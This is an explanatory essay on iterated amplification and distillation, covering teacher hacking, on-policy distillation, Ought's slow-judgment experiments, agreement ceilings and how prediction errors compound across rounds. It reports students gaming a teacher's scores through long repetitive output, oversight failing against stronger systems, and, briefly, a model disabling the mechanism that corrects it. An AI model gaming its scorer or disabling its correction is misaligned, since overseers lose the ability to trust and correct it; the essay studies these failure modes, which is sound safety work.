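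He also claimed that, with unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both methods lead X to the answer that the amplified overseer rates highest. Wei Dai and Shah objected that his version of imitation already included a search for the highest-scoring answer. If the overseer deliberately considers only a few options, an imitator should do the same, even if a wider search would find a higher-scoring answer. He replied that an overseer in imitative amplification is free to run the wide search, and that forbidding this might be hard without making the system less capable. The safety advantage of imitation therefore depends partly on how the overseer works.

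Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examined six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explained why they think each one fails. Their paper is about imitating humans, but an amplified process can do things no single person can.

Hubinger's argument is about a perfect imitator, so it does not show what happens when X has limited capacity and imitates imperfectly, which is the case Christiano considers. The choice between imitation and scores therefore depends largely on how well X can copy the amplified process and how easily its answers can fool the overseer.

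### Teacher hacking

Recent experiments with language models show that a student can get better at matching its teacher while getting worse at the task. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, called this "teacher hacking". The student matches the teacher even on new examples, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones, but it does so only because it has learned the teacher's flaws.

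To measure this, Tiapkin and colleagues used three models. The "oracle", a model with 3 billion parameters, represented the ground truth. A smaller teacher learned from the oracle's answers. The student trained briefly on the oracle's answers, then learned from the teacher. The tasks were summarizing news articles, translating English into German, and following instructions.

In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher trained a 250-million-parameter student for 50 passes over a fixed set of summaries. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose.

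The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training, and one to three passes through a fixed set did no harm. When the researchers used fewer questions with several answers to each, the student matched the teacher about as well as before but ended up further from the oracle. For distillation, this favors using the overseer's time on many different questions. The 2018 procedure, which kept producing new pairs and discarded each one after about ten uses, was closer to the safer approach of writing new answers throughout training than to 50 passes through a fixed set.

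Iterated amplification has no oracle, so one can measure only the distance from X to the amplified process. Tiapkin and colleagues found that with fresh data this distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate, and that teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that pattern. The distance can therefore still help warn of teacher hacking.

Avoiding teacher hacking does not remove the teacher's mistakes, because a perfect copy repeats them all. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows that when the copy is imperfect, the student's differences from the teacher can add to those mistakes or partly cancel them.

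### When the student's own text earns the score

Many language-model developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next word. Although this looks like imitating steps, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that a common version of it is equivalent to reinforcement learning. The student's reward for each word is

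log p_teacher(word | text so far)

plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The teacher therefore acts as a scorer of the student's text, and the student can exploit it.

In one experiment, a larger model taught a smaller one to solve competition mathematics problems. After training, 99.4 percent of the student's responses hit the length limit, and 38 percent were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own responses, 2.1 percent hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, but the training curves were as smooth as those of a successful run.

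Even before training, the teacher gave its best scores to the student's longest and most repetitive responses, although it rarely wrote such text itself. In iterated amplification, an amplified process that gives good verdicts may likewise be a poor judge of X's answers, especially when they are unlike anything it would write. An overseer would notice a page of repeated sentences, but H' might not if it does most of the scoring.

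*Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that a student can get a high score by repeating itself. Once text repeats, the teacher predicts more repetition, and its predictions move closer to the student's. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference between teacher and student 63-fold without improving the student's reasoning.

Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring responses that reached the length limit, which raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2 to 13.2 percent. Accuracy was higher, at 16.4 percent, when they started with a student that had already had ordinary supervised training. This fits the idea of imitating first and then learning from scores, though the experiments used only small models and mathematics problems.

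Even in the successful runs, the teacher's scores made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. On one set of problems, training raised the student's accuracy on a single attempt from 20.9 to 37.1 percent, but the untrained student could solve every problem the trained one solved if given enough attempts. These experiments therefore do not support the hope that scoring leads X to ideas it could not already produce.

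### Copying steps without the ability to finish

Imitating steps can fail even if every step is a good one for the teacher. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example with two routes to a solution. The teacher takes route 1 in 80 percent of cases and does well on both routes, so it succeeds 94 percent of the time. The student succeeds on route 1 only 10 percent of the time and on route 2 80 percent of the time. It usually takes route 2, for an overall success rate of 66 percent. If the student copies the teacher's choice of route but is no better at finishing it, its success rate is

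0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24

The student matches the teacher's choice perfectly but does much worse. Similarly, X could copy the overseer's decision to build a cost estimate from its parts without being able to estimate the parts.

Distillation can also remove useful behavior that a student already had. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) studied distillation for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. When a student gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does, training pushes that probability down, even if the action leads to success. In one student, the average probability of successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavored fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates, and the student began failing tasks it had been able to do.

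High agreement with the teacher is therefore an uncertain measure of success. In one experiment from *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the run with the highest success rate, about 54 percent, also had the lowest agreement with the teacher. That run used about three times as much text from the teacher as the other runs, so its advantage may have come from the extra supervision.

The three signals compare as follows:

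| Signal | What training does | Overseer time | The plan that cuts off the hospital | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Makes the verdicts more likely | One full run for each verdict, which X can reuse | X repeats it in 1% of answers | X copies the process's mistakes, or only its failures when the successes are too hard to copy |
| Scores | Raises the average score of X's answers | One evaluation for each new answer, often shorter than a full run | X almost never gives it | X learns answers that the overseer wrongly approves |
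| Recorded steps | Makes each entry in the transcript more likely | No more than for the verdict, but X answers more slowly | X repeats the steps that lead to it, also in 1% of answers | X starts on methods that it cannot finish, or loses methods that worked for it |

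## The first round: experiments on predicting slow human judgments

The first round has the simplest target, whichever signal X trains on. The overseer gets no useful help from X yet, so distilling the overseer's verdict means predicting one person's slow judgment.

Ought ran a project on this prediction problem in 2017 and 2018. The project's web page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes the early distillation step as "similar to predicting slow judgments in AI-complete problems". A problem is AI-complete if solving every version of it would take the full range of human intelligence. Choosing between transit designs probably qualifies. The similarity weakens in later rounds, once the copies' replies start to shape the verdict.

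Ought suggested that a slow judgment could take five hours, and at that rate one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to make 10,000 of them. It proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and training a model on both. The project also aimed for calibrated models, whose confidence matches how often they are right. A system can use a calibrated model's confidence to detect unfamiliar questions, then refer them to a person or choose an action that is safe whatever the answer is.

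### Two tasks and three time limits

Evans and Stuhlmüller, who also wrote the 2019 project proposals discussed earlier, reported the results with colleagues in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Existing datasets of film reviews, court verdicts and reviewers' scores did not include a fast judgment from the same person or record the time spent, so the researchers made their own.

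In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million. The angle is 142.5 degrees and Moscow has more than 12 million people, so the product is far above 15 million. Someone who knows the population can see this without working out the angle, since any angle above about one degree makes the product too large, but others have to estimate both numbers.

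In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Professional fact-checkers had already rated the statements. In both tasks people answered with a probability, and they saw the same question at three stages.

| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
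| Extra time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments at all three stages | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Median questions per person | 5 | 5 |

Over 800 people took part, which means many of them did both tasks. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. On average, only about three people answered each Fermi question and about two judged each political statement. People had up to eight minutes for the slow answers but could stop earlier, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds.

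### Predicting the slow answers

The models predicted the probability that a particular person gave at the slow stage, and their score was the mean squared error. If a person said 90 percent and the model predicted 70 percent, the squared error was 0.2², or 0.04. The expected error is lowest when the prediction equals the average answer one should expect, so this score rewards calibration.

Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow labels during training to imitate a project that could collect only a few. They called this masking. Light masking kept the slow labels for 10 percent of person-question pairs, and heavy masking kept them for 3 percent.

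Most of the models came from collaborative filtering, the technique that predicts how someone will rate a film from the ratings of similar people. Two were standard versions, nearest neighbours and a matrix method called SVD, and two used neural networks. Another model, a hierarchical regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and modelled how they changed with time, without using the question's text or who was answering.

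| Method | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, heavy masking | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, linear over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
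| Clairvoyant | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

On Politifact the best model scored 0.123, against 0.137 for always predicting 50 percent. The square roots of these scores correspond to typical errors of 35 and 37 percentage points. The improvement on Fermi was larger, from 0.138 to 0.098, which reduced the typical error from 37 points to 31. With heavy masking, the best scores were 0.127 on Politifact and 0.112 on Fermi, so the models kept about two-thirds of a small gain. This is not strong evidence that fast labels can replace slow ones, because the fast and slow answers were not very different.

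### What the clairvoyant models add

Two of the comparisons used the correct answers, which the other models did not have. The "clairvoyant" model predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence, and it did worse than always predicting 50 percent. Its scores reveal how unsure people still were after their slow judgment. If someone gives probability p to the correct answer, the clairvoyant error is (1 − p)² and the error of predicting 50 percent is (p − 0.5)². The difference between them is 0.75 − p, which gives an average p of

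0.75 − (0.242 − 0.137) = 0.645 on Politifact

0.75 − (0.216 − 0.138) = 0.672 on Fermi

So even at the slow stage, people gave the correct answer a probability of only about two-thirds on average.

The "clairvoyant mean" model also knew the correct answer, but predicted the probability that people typically gave when that was the answer. It scored 0.112 on Politifact, better than any model without the answers. Evans and colleagues took this to suggest that a model with strong language and reasoning skills could improve on their results. But on Fermi, the hierarchical regression scored better (0.098 against 0.111) without knowing any correct answers. It had seen other people's answers to the same question, which were more useful than the correct answer for predicting people's mistakes and doubts. A distilled model likewise needs to know what the overseer would conclude, which can differ from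 what is correct.

### Why the data could not settle the matter

The researchers concluded that their dataset had "serious limitations" and was probably a poor test of the problem, for three reasons.

Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped, and the two sets of answers were too similar. The researchers recommended tasks that need more research and in which answers improve gradually with extra work, since people won't put in effort that seems unlikely to help.

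An earlier pilot, described in Evans's slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, found a wider gap between quick and slow answers. On Fermi questions, the quickest answers were right 59 percent of the time and the slowest 79 percent. On Politifact, the figures were 56 and 65 percent. The pilot's first time limit was shorter, at 5 seconds for Fermi and 20 for Politifact, which may partly explain why the gap was wider.

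Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. The researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good, so the models could learn little from knowing who was answering. Many people gave only a few answers, and each answer carried little information because it was only a choice among 20 probabilities for a true-or-false question. The researchers suggested more answers per person, practice questions and richer responses, such as a written review. They had also tried to collect researchers' ratings of how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, where the right answer depends on the person, but too few volunteers took part.

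Finally, there were fewer than 2,500 questions per task, too few for the models to learn from the text which questions people would find hard. The researchers tried adding language models, but these overfitted.

A more important limit for distillation is that the study provides almost no evidence about new questions. The researchers drew the test set at random from all the judgments, so the same people and questions could appear in both training and testing. They removed the test person's medium answer to the test question, and usually the fast one, but kept other people's answers to that question. The hierarchical regression relied entirely on those answers, so it had no basis for predicting judgments on a question that no one had answered. X always faces such questions, because it has to predict the verdict on a transit design that no person has judged yet.

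### What carries over to distillation

The weak results do not show that the first distillation is infeasible. The models were small, had no useful knowledge of the world, and were trained on a few thousand slow answers from hundreds of people. In iterated amplification, X would learn from one overseer, or from a model of that overseer, and could start as a language model that already has considerable knowledge of cities and budgets.

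The experiments also do not show that fast judgments can stand in for slow ones. In the pilot, Evans held the total cost of human work fixed and varied how people divided their time. Models did better with a mix of quick and slower answers than with mostly the quickest ones. He also warned that a system optimized for a signal that is easy to collect may do well by the standard of slow judgment at first and then diverge from it. For example, someone glancing at a transit design may like the map and not notice that the passenger forecasts are inflated, and training on more of these quick judgments would not correct the error.

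The pilot also shows that a slow judgment can be worse in some respects than a fast one. With more time, Politifact participants became more accurate but much more confident, and their squared error against the fact-checkers' verdicts tended to rise. A model that predicted their slow judgments perfectly would have reproduced this overconfidence.

### Agreement on the cases that deliberation changed

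When fast and slow answers mostly agree, a model can have a high average score without learning anything about the effect of deliberation. Suppose an overseer gives a fast and a slow answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about transit, and the two differ on 150 of them. A model that copies the fast answers then matches 85 percent of the slow answers.

| Model | Right on the 850 unchanged answers | Right on the 150 changed answers | Overall agreement |
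|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the fast answer | 850 | 0 | 85% |
| Predicts some changes | 800 | 75 | 87.5% |
| Predicts more changes | 740 | 100 | 84% |

The model that finds two-thirds of the changes has the lowest overall agreement, because it also reverses 110 answers that the overseer kept. The answer about the plan that cuts off the hospital would probably be among the 150 that changed, since the problem shows up only when someone studies the route map. A test should therefore report agreement on changed and unchanged answers separately. This requires recording the overseer's fast answer, which takes seconds, and asking enough test questions to get a usable sample of changed answers.

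The 15 percent is in a realistic range. In the pilot, 12 percent of Politifact answers and 13 percent of Fermi answers crossed 50 percent between the first and second time limits. Another 11 and 13 percent crossed at the next stage, and 5 and 6 percent at the last.

Academic peer review provides a larger example. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply, and may then revise their score. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared more than 70,000 scores before and after the replies. The score stayed the same in 81 percent of cases in 2024 and 75 percent in 2025, so copying the first score would have predicted the final one correctly at those rates.

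The changes it missed would have mattered out of proportion to their number, because most were on borderline papers. The most common was a rise from 5 to 6. The conference accepted about 30 percent of submissions, and nearly 20 percent of the papers ranked in the top 30 percent before the replies were no longer in that group afterwards.

Reviewers can also change a score for reasons other than a better argument. Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores were the strongest predictors of a change, and that disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10 percent. They had no control group, so they could not measure how much of this came from reviewers influencing each other. If an overseer's verdicts also drift towards the copies' replies, X will learn the drift along with the reasoning.

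It is also easy to score a model against the wrong version of a judgment. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, studied a language-processing conference where 29.7 percent of overall scores changed after the authors replied to reviewers. Four language models predicted the scores from the original reviews. The larger of two Qwen models, a 27-billion-parameter model, came within half a point of the first score 79 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the smaller one. Against the revised scores, the smaller model did better, with 78 percent to the larger model's 75. Always predicting the most common score achieved about 70 percent against either set of scores, and one of the four models did worse than that against the first scores. A distillation dataset needs to record which stage each judgment comes from, because otherwise an evaluation may favor the model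 that is better at predicting first impressions.

### Agreement between people as a ceiling

People often disagree even after careful work, which limits how well any model can predict their judgments. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own field, such as reports and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers then trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 65.7 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time.

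These figures are closer together than they would be on a scale where guessing scored zero. The researchers counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and scored the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus their difference. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore have scored at least 50 percent.

A model can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose there are no ties and a share p of experts prefers the more popular of two pieces of work. Two experts chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the more popular piece agrees with a random expert with probability p, which is never lower. If p were 0.82 for every comparison, the experts would agree with each other about 70 percent of the time, while the model could agree with them 82 percent of the time.

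The best possible score for the grader depends on how the experts' disagreement is spread across comparisons. If they were unanimous on 42 percent of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they would agree with each other 71 percent of the time, and no model could agree with them more often than that. Other patterns of disagreement would allow a score of up to 82 percent, so the grader falls short of the limit by between 5 and 17 points. It also agreed less with experts about work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own style of answer. Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

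Agreement between humans is even less of a ceiling when a model is compared with an average of several people. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of 504 ICLR submissions. It held out one human reviewer for each paper and measured how close that reviewer and the model each came to the average of the other human reviewers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.882 and the held-out humans scored 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement.

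An average of several people's judgments is easier to match than one person's judgment, so a model can score higher than the reviewers in this comparison without judging better. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each reviewer's distance from the average of the other two is 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so their mean agreement, which is one minus the mean distance, is 0.8. A model that gives every paper 0.5, whatever its content, is 0.1, 0 and 0.1 away from the same averages and scores 0.93.

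A similar effect may be present in real scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but they used a narrower part of the scale than people did. Humans also rated papers chosen for a talk higher than those chosen for a poster, and none of the models reproduced this difference. The best model in *Style over Substance?* ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so it did more than give middling scores.

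*What Users Cannot See* (2026), which had models and clinical experts rate emotional support, found the same effect and cautioned against concluding from it that models outperform people. On the hardest category, two experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance, while the models' agreement with the experts' average was 0.63 and 0.65.

Iterated amplification aims to capture one overseer's considered judgment, so an average over many people is the wrong reference. Averaging would smooth out the overseer's own views, such as how patient the city should be about future costs. The relevant ceiling on prediction accuracy is how often the overseer reaches the same verdict twice, which one could measure by asking them the same questions again after a few weeks.

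### Predicting how discussion changes a verdict

A model that simulates a group's discussion can also appear to succeed by copying starting opinions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used a real 2017 citizens' panel in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 percent wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3 percent after reading and hearing presentations, and 59.2 percent after a three-day discussion session.

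The researchers had each of six language models play 498 citizens, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. Before the simulated citizens received any information, their support for resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the models. After three rounds of debate, a majority favored halting construction under all six models. Opinions shifted almost as much when each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier remarks, so much of the change did not come from discussion.

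Telling the simulated citizens their real counterparts' initial answers brought the final result closer to the panel's. Jang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the models adopting the opinions they were given. Since the panel's overall opinion barely changed, repeating the initial opinions predicted the final result well. The researchers had only group totals for the later stages, so they could not see which individuals changed their minds, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the totals.

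When asked directly, all six models correctly identified what the real panel had recommended, yet their simulated citizens still reached the opposite conclusion. Such prior knowledge also complicates repeating the 2018 study with current language models, which may have been trained on the published fact-checks of the Politifact statements.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) found a different mismatch in 100 groups solving a logic puzzle. Shao gave each simulated member a real participant's answer from before the discussion. In the comparisons that best matched how people and models took part, the simulated groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement did not indicate whether the group was right.

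The models in these simulations were not trained on the verdicts they were meant to reproduce. Distillation would provide that training, so the simulations are weak evidence against it. They do show that a language model's general knowledge of people is not enough to predict how deliberation will change their views. A closer test of the first round would train a model on one person's slow verdicts, test it on new questions, and report a separate score for questions where deliberation changed the person's fast answer. Slow human verdicts are expensive to collect, which is a serious obstacle, so some experiments train fast models on the verdicts of slower AI judges instead.

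## How prediction errors accumulate from round to round

Suppose that after the first round, X correctly predicts the overseer's slow verdicts on 99 percent of new questions. In the second round, copies of this X help the overseer, and about one reply in a hundred is wrong. Some of the overseer's verdicts will then be wrong too, and the next version of X will train on them as if they were right.

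### A bound on the error

Let e[n] be the share of questions on which X[n] gives a different answer from the one the overseer would have reached if every subanswer had been right, down to the simplest subquestion. The distillation error, d, measures only X's disagreement with the verdicts of its own round. Assume d is the same in every round, each verdict needs k subanswers, and one wrong subanswer makes the verdict wrong.

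The chance that at least one of the k subanswers is wrong is at most k × e[n], even if errors tend to occur together. Distillation adds at most d, so

e[n+1] ≤ d + k × e[n]

In the first round the overseer works alone, so e[1] is at most d. Applying the step repeatedly gives

e[n] ≤ d × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1))

With two subanswers per verdict and a distillation error of 1 percent, five rounds look like this:

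| Round | Calculation | Bound on the error | Error if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% + 2 × 1% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1% + 2 × 3% | 7% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 1% + 2 × 7% | 15% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 1% + 2 × 15% | 31% | 26.8% |

Someone who compared each X only with the verdicts it trained on would find 99 percent agreement in all five rounds.

The multiplier in the fifth round is 31, which is also the number of people that X[5] stands in for. A prediction can go wrong in each person's piece of work. After ten rounds the multiplier is 1,023, and the distillation error would have to be less than about one in ten thousand to keep the bound below 10 percent.

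A verdict is more likely to be wrong when it depends on more subanswers. In a 2016 post, Christiano described a combination of fallible decisions that is bad 10 percent of the time. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, gives the same example with ten decisions that each fail 1 percent of the time, where a single failure makes the whole combination bad. The exact failure rate is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. Combining ten of these combinations raises it to 63 percent, and combining ten of those larger combinations raises it above 99.9 percent.

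Christiano warned that the failure probability could quickly approach 1 even if it started exponentially small. If each decision had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, a system built through nine rounds of combining ten decisions at a time would still fail more than half the time. Making the first model ten times more reliable would delay this by only one round.

Christiano was using a stricter notion of failure than a wrong answer. A policy is a rule for how a system responds to whatever it encounters. He called a policy ε-close to benign if some benign distribution over policies is within a total variation distance of ε from it. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. This is like drawing a system that is aligned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε.

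An ε of 1 percent therefore allows one draw in a hundred in which the system does as much damage as it can. An adversarial copy would choose the most harmful reply, so it is reasonable to assume in this case that one bad part spoils the whole. That assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. For example, a slightly low estimate of track repairs will often leave the choice between two transit designs unchanged.

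### The five depths of permutation powering

Permutation powering, the 2018 task of finding where an item ends up after many steps, has the same structure as this calculation. Its questions fall into five levels. H can answer those at the lowest level without X, and each question at a higher level requires two answers from the level below.

Here too, one wrong reply makes the final answer wrong. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so a wrong halfway item leads to a wrong final item unless a second mistake happens to undo the first. If X's distillation error had been 1 percent at every level, the bound would have allowed up to 31 percent of answers to the longest questions to be wrong.

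In some of the other 2018 tasks, an error by X is less likely to make H's answer wrong. In union find, X may name the wrong point on the way to the label, but H still gets the right label if that point belongs to the same group. In sequential assignments, combining two values gives one of only eight numbers, so a wrong input will sometimes give the right result.

In an appendix on training dynamics, Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on permutation powering separately for each level. X was always less accurate than the amplified process it was imitating, and this gap corresponds to d in the formula. The process at each level was slightly less accurate than X at the level below, because it needed several correct replies from X to get one verdict right. This second gap corresponds to k × e[n]. The process was most accurate on questions of two or three steps, followed by X on the same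 questions, then the process on four to seven steps, and so on down to X on the longest questions.

The gap between one level and the next was small, however, and X ended up close to a model trained on correct answers. The main reason is probably that the distillation error was far below 1 percent on the easy levels. If each level has its own distillation error, d1 for the easiest to d5 for the hardest, the bound becomes

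e[5] ≤ d5 + 2 × d4 + 4 × d3 + 8 × d2 + 16 × d1

A mistake on the easiest questions counts sixteen times, but the amplified process quickly came close to perfect accuracy on those. If, to use invented figures, the distillation error were 0.01 percent on each of the two easiest levels and 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent on the next three, the error on the longest questions would be at most 2.6 percent.

X could keep correcting its mistakes on the easy levels because the rounds overlapped. In the formula, X[2] is finished before X[3] begins, so X[2]'s mistakes stay in the training data permanently. In the 2018 experiments, a single X trained on all five levels at once. When X improved on three-step questions, the next targets for six-step questions improved too, and the old targets soon dropped out of the training data, so an early mistake did lasting damage only if X kept making it.

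This protection is weaker for a transit question. X might learn to calculate the interest on a construction loan almost perfectly. But many verdicts depend on how much the city should care about later years, which is also a subquestion near the bottom of the tree, and X is unlikely to predict the overseer's view on it with only one error in ten thousand.

### When the overseer catches errors

So far the overseer has accepted every reply. Now suppose that a wrong subanswer gets past the overseer and changes the verdict with probability p. The number of errors passed on per error received is r = k × p, and as long as errors are fairly rare,

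e[n+1] = d + r × e[n]

If r is below 1, the error settles at d / (1 − r). With r = 0.5 and d = 1 percent, the error rises from 1 percent to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88 percent, approaching 2 percent. If r is 1, the error grows by d each round. If r is above 1, it grows by more each round than the last.

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | Settles at 2% |
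| 0.9 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% | Settles at 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 15.9% | 57% | Grows faster and faster |

A factor below 1 also limits the damage from a single bad round. If one distillation adds an extra 10 percentage points of error, about 0.6 points remain four rounds later when r is 0.5, compared with all 10 when r is 1.

The more subanswers the overseer uses, the larger the share of wrong replies it must stop. To keep r at 0.5, it must stop 75 percent of them with two subanswers and 95 percent with ten. With ten, it must stop more than 90 percent just to keep r below 1. Cutting a question into small pieces may make each copy harder to mislead, but it also creates more places where an error can enter. One critic argued that the two effects could cancel out.

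The shortest-path task shows how an overseer can stop errors without knowing the answer. When H had to find the first point on a route, it asked X for a candidate and got a second one by either asking X again or picking a random neighbor of the starting point. H rejected any candidate that had no link from the start. If both had a link, H asked X how far each was from the destination and kept the closer one. A poor suggestion could therefore enter the training data only if H chose it over another candidate. But H relied on X's own distance estimates, so H could still be misled if X misjudged both candidates in the same way.

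AlexMennen argued that in AlphaGo Zero, the next search more than makes up for what distillation loses. This amounts to a factor below 1, which the rules of Go help to enforce. For transit designs, the factor depends on the overseer and may rise as X takes on questions that the overseer understands less well. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied a related arrangement in which each system oversees a somewhat stronger one. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52 percent of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and less often at larger gaps. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten of every eleven game points.

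If the factor r rises, the error can grow quickly even after several rounds in which it looked stable. Suppose r is 0.5 for five rounds and 1.5 afterwards. The error is about 1.9 percent after the fifth round and 28 percent after the tenth.

### Errors that an average hides

An error rate of 1 percent can mean that X fails on every question 1 percent of the time, or that it always fails on the same 1 percent of questions. Asking several copies of X exposes occasional failures, because the other copies disagree. It doesn't help with questions X always gets wrong, and it can raise the failure rate on questions X usually gets wrong. If each copy fails independently 80 percent of the time on a particular question, a majority of three copies fails about 90 percent of the time. A commenter on Christiano's 2016 post pointed out that the argument for combining copies seemed to assume a small chance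 of failure on every input.

Copies of X share the same training, so they are likely to fail in the same ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that even separately developed language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. An overseer who uses copies of X to check other copies of X is relying on the most similar judges available.

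Consistent errors also survive distillation more easily than random ones because they have a pattern X can learn, such as underestimating maintenance costs. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, made a similar point about a strong model learning from a weaker supervisor. The strong model might ignore the supervisor's flaws, but learning them could also help it predict its training data better.

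Rare catastrophic errors, such as the plan that cuts off the hospital, also barely affect an average. One participant in the debates about the scheme argued that ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar questions are manageable, since one can repeatedly retrain the model on those questions until it settles. A model that fails by disabling the mechanism for correcting it is a harder case. The formula assumes that there is always a next round, but there might not be one after such a failure.

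The average also depends on the questions, and the e[n] that matters for the next round is the error on the subquestions the overseer will ask. If X is wrong on 1 percent of its test questions but on 10 percent of those subquestions, the bound for the next round is 21 percent instead of 3 percent. With a transit system, the designer cannot cover all of those subquestions in advance, because a better X lets the overseer ask questions that didn't come up in earlier rounds, such as how a change in fares would affect housing along a new line.

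One proposal was for each model to pass any question it is unsure about to the model before it, until the question reaches the human overseer. Critics pointed out that a detector of unfamiliar questions trained in one round cannot learn from the questions of later rounds, which do not exist yet. A defender of amplification replied that the method mainly handles unfamiliar questions by breaking them into familiar pieces. He agreed that one would need a guarantee about questions that nobody can sample, and thought providing it would be hard but easier than solving the whole alignment problem.

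### An experiment with deliberate failures

The hand-written H in the 2018 experiments never made a mistake of its own. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whom Christiano funded, wanted to see what happens when the overseer fails. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt the 2018 program to reinforcement learning, inject failures into the overseer, and measure how the overall failure rate changes. Möhn hoped to find out whether amplification needs a separate procedure to make copies more reliable, or whether training already does this. He later decided to inject failures into the original supervised version first.

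His first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, describes experiments on that supervised version. He used a very small model and easy tasks so that he could run everything on his own machine and find mistakes quickly. Encouragingly, X learned to be more reliable than the amplified process that trained it.

This is the reverse of the 2018 pattern, in which X always trailed the process, and a simple mechanism could produce it. Suppose the process gives the right item in 90 percent of its verdicts on a question and a random wrong item in the rest. After imitation training, X assigns the right item a probability of about 90 percent. If X always answers with its most probable item, distillation removes the errors on that question. But X repeats the 10 percent failure rate if it samples its answer from those probabilities, as with the harmful transit plan in the earlier comparison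 of training signals.

This mechanism works only if the overseer's errors have no pattern. If the overseer always gave the same wrong answer to one kind of question, X would learn that answer as the most probable one and always repeat the mistake. In the 2018 experiments, most errors in the targets came from X's own weak spots, which probably had more of a pattern than failures a researcher injects at random.

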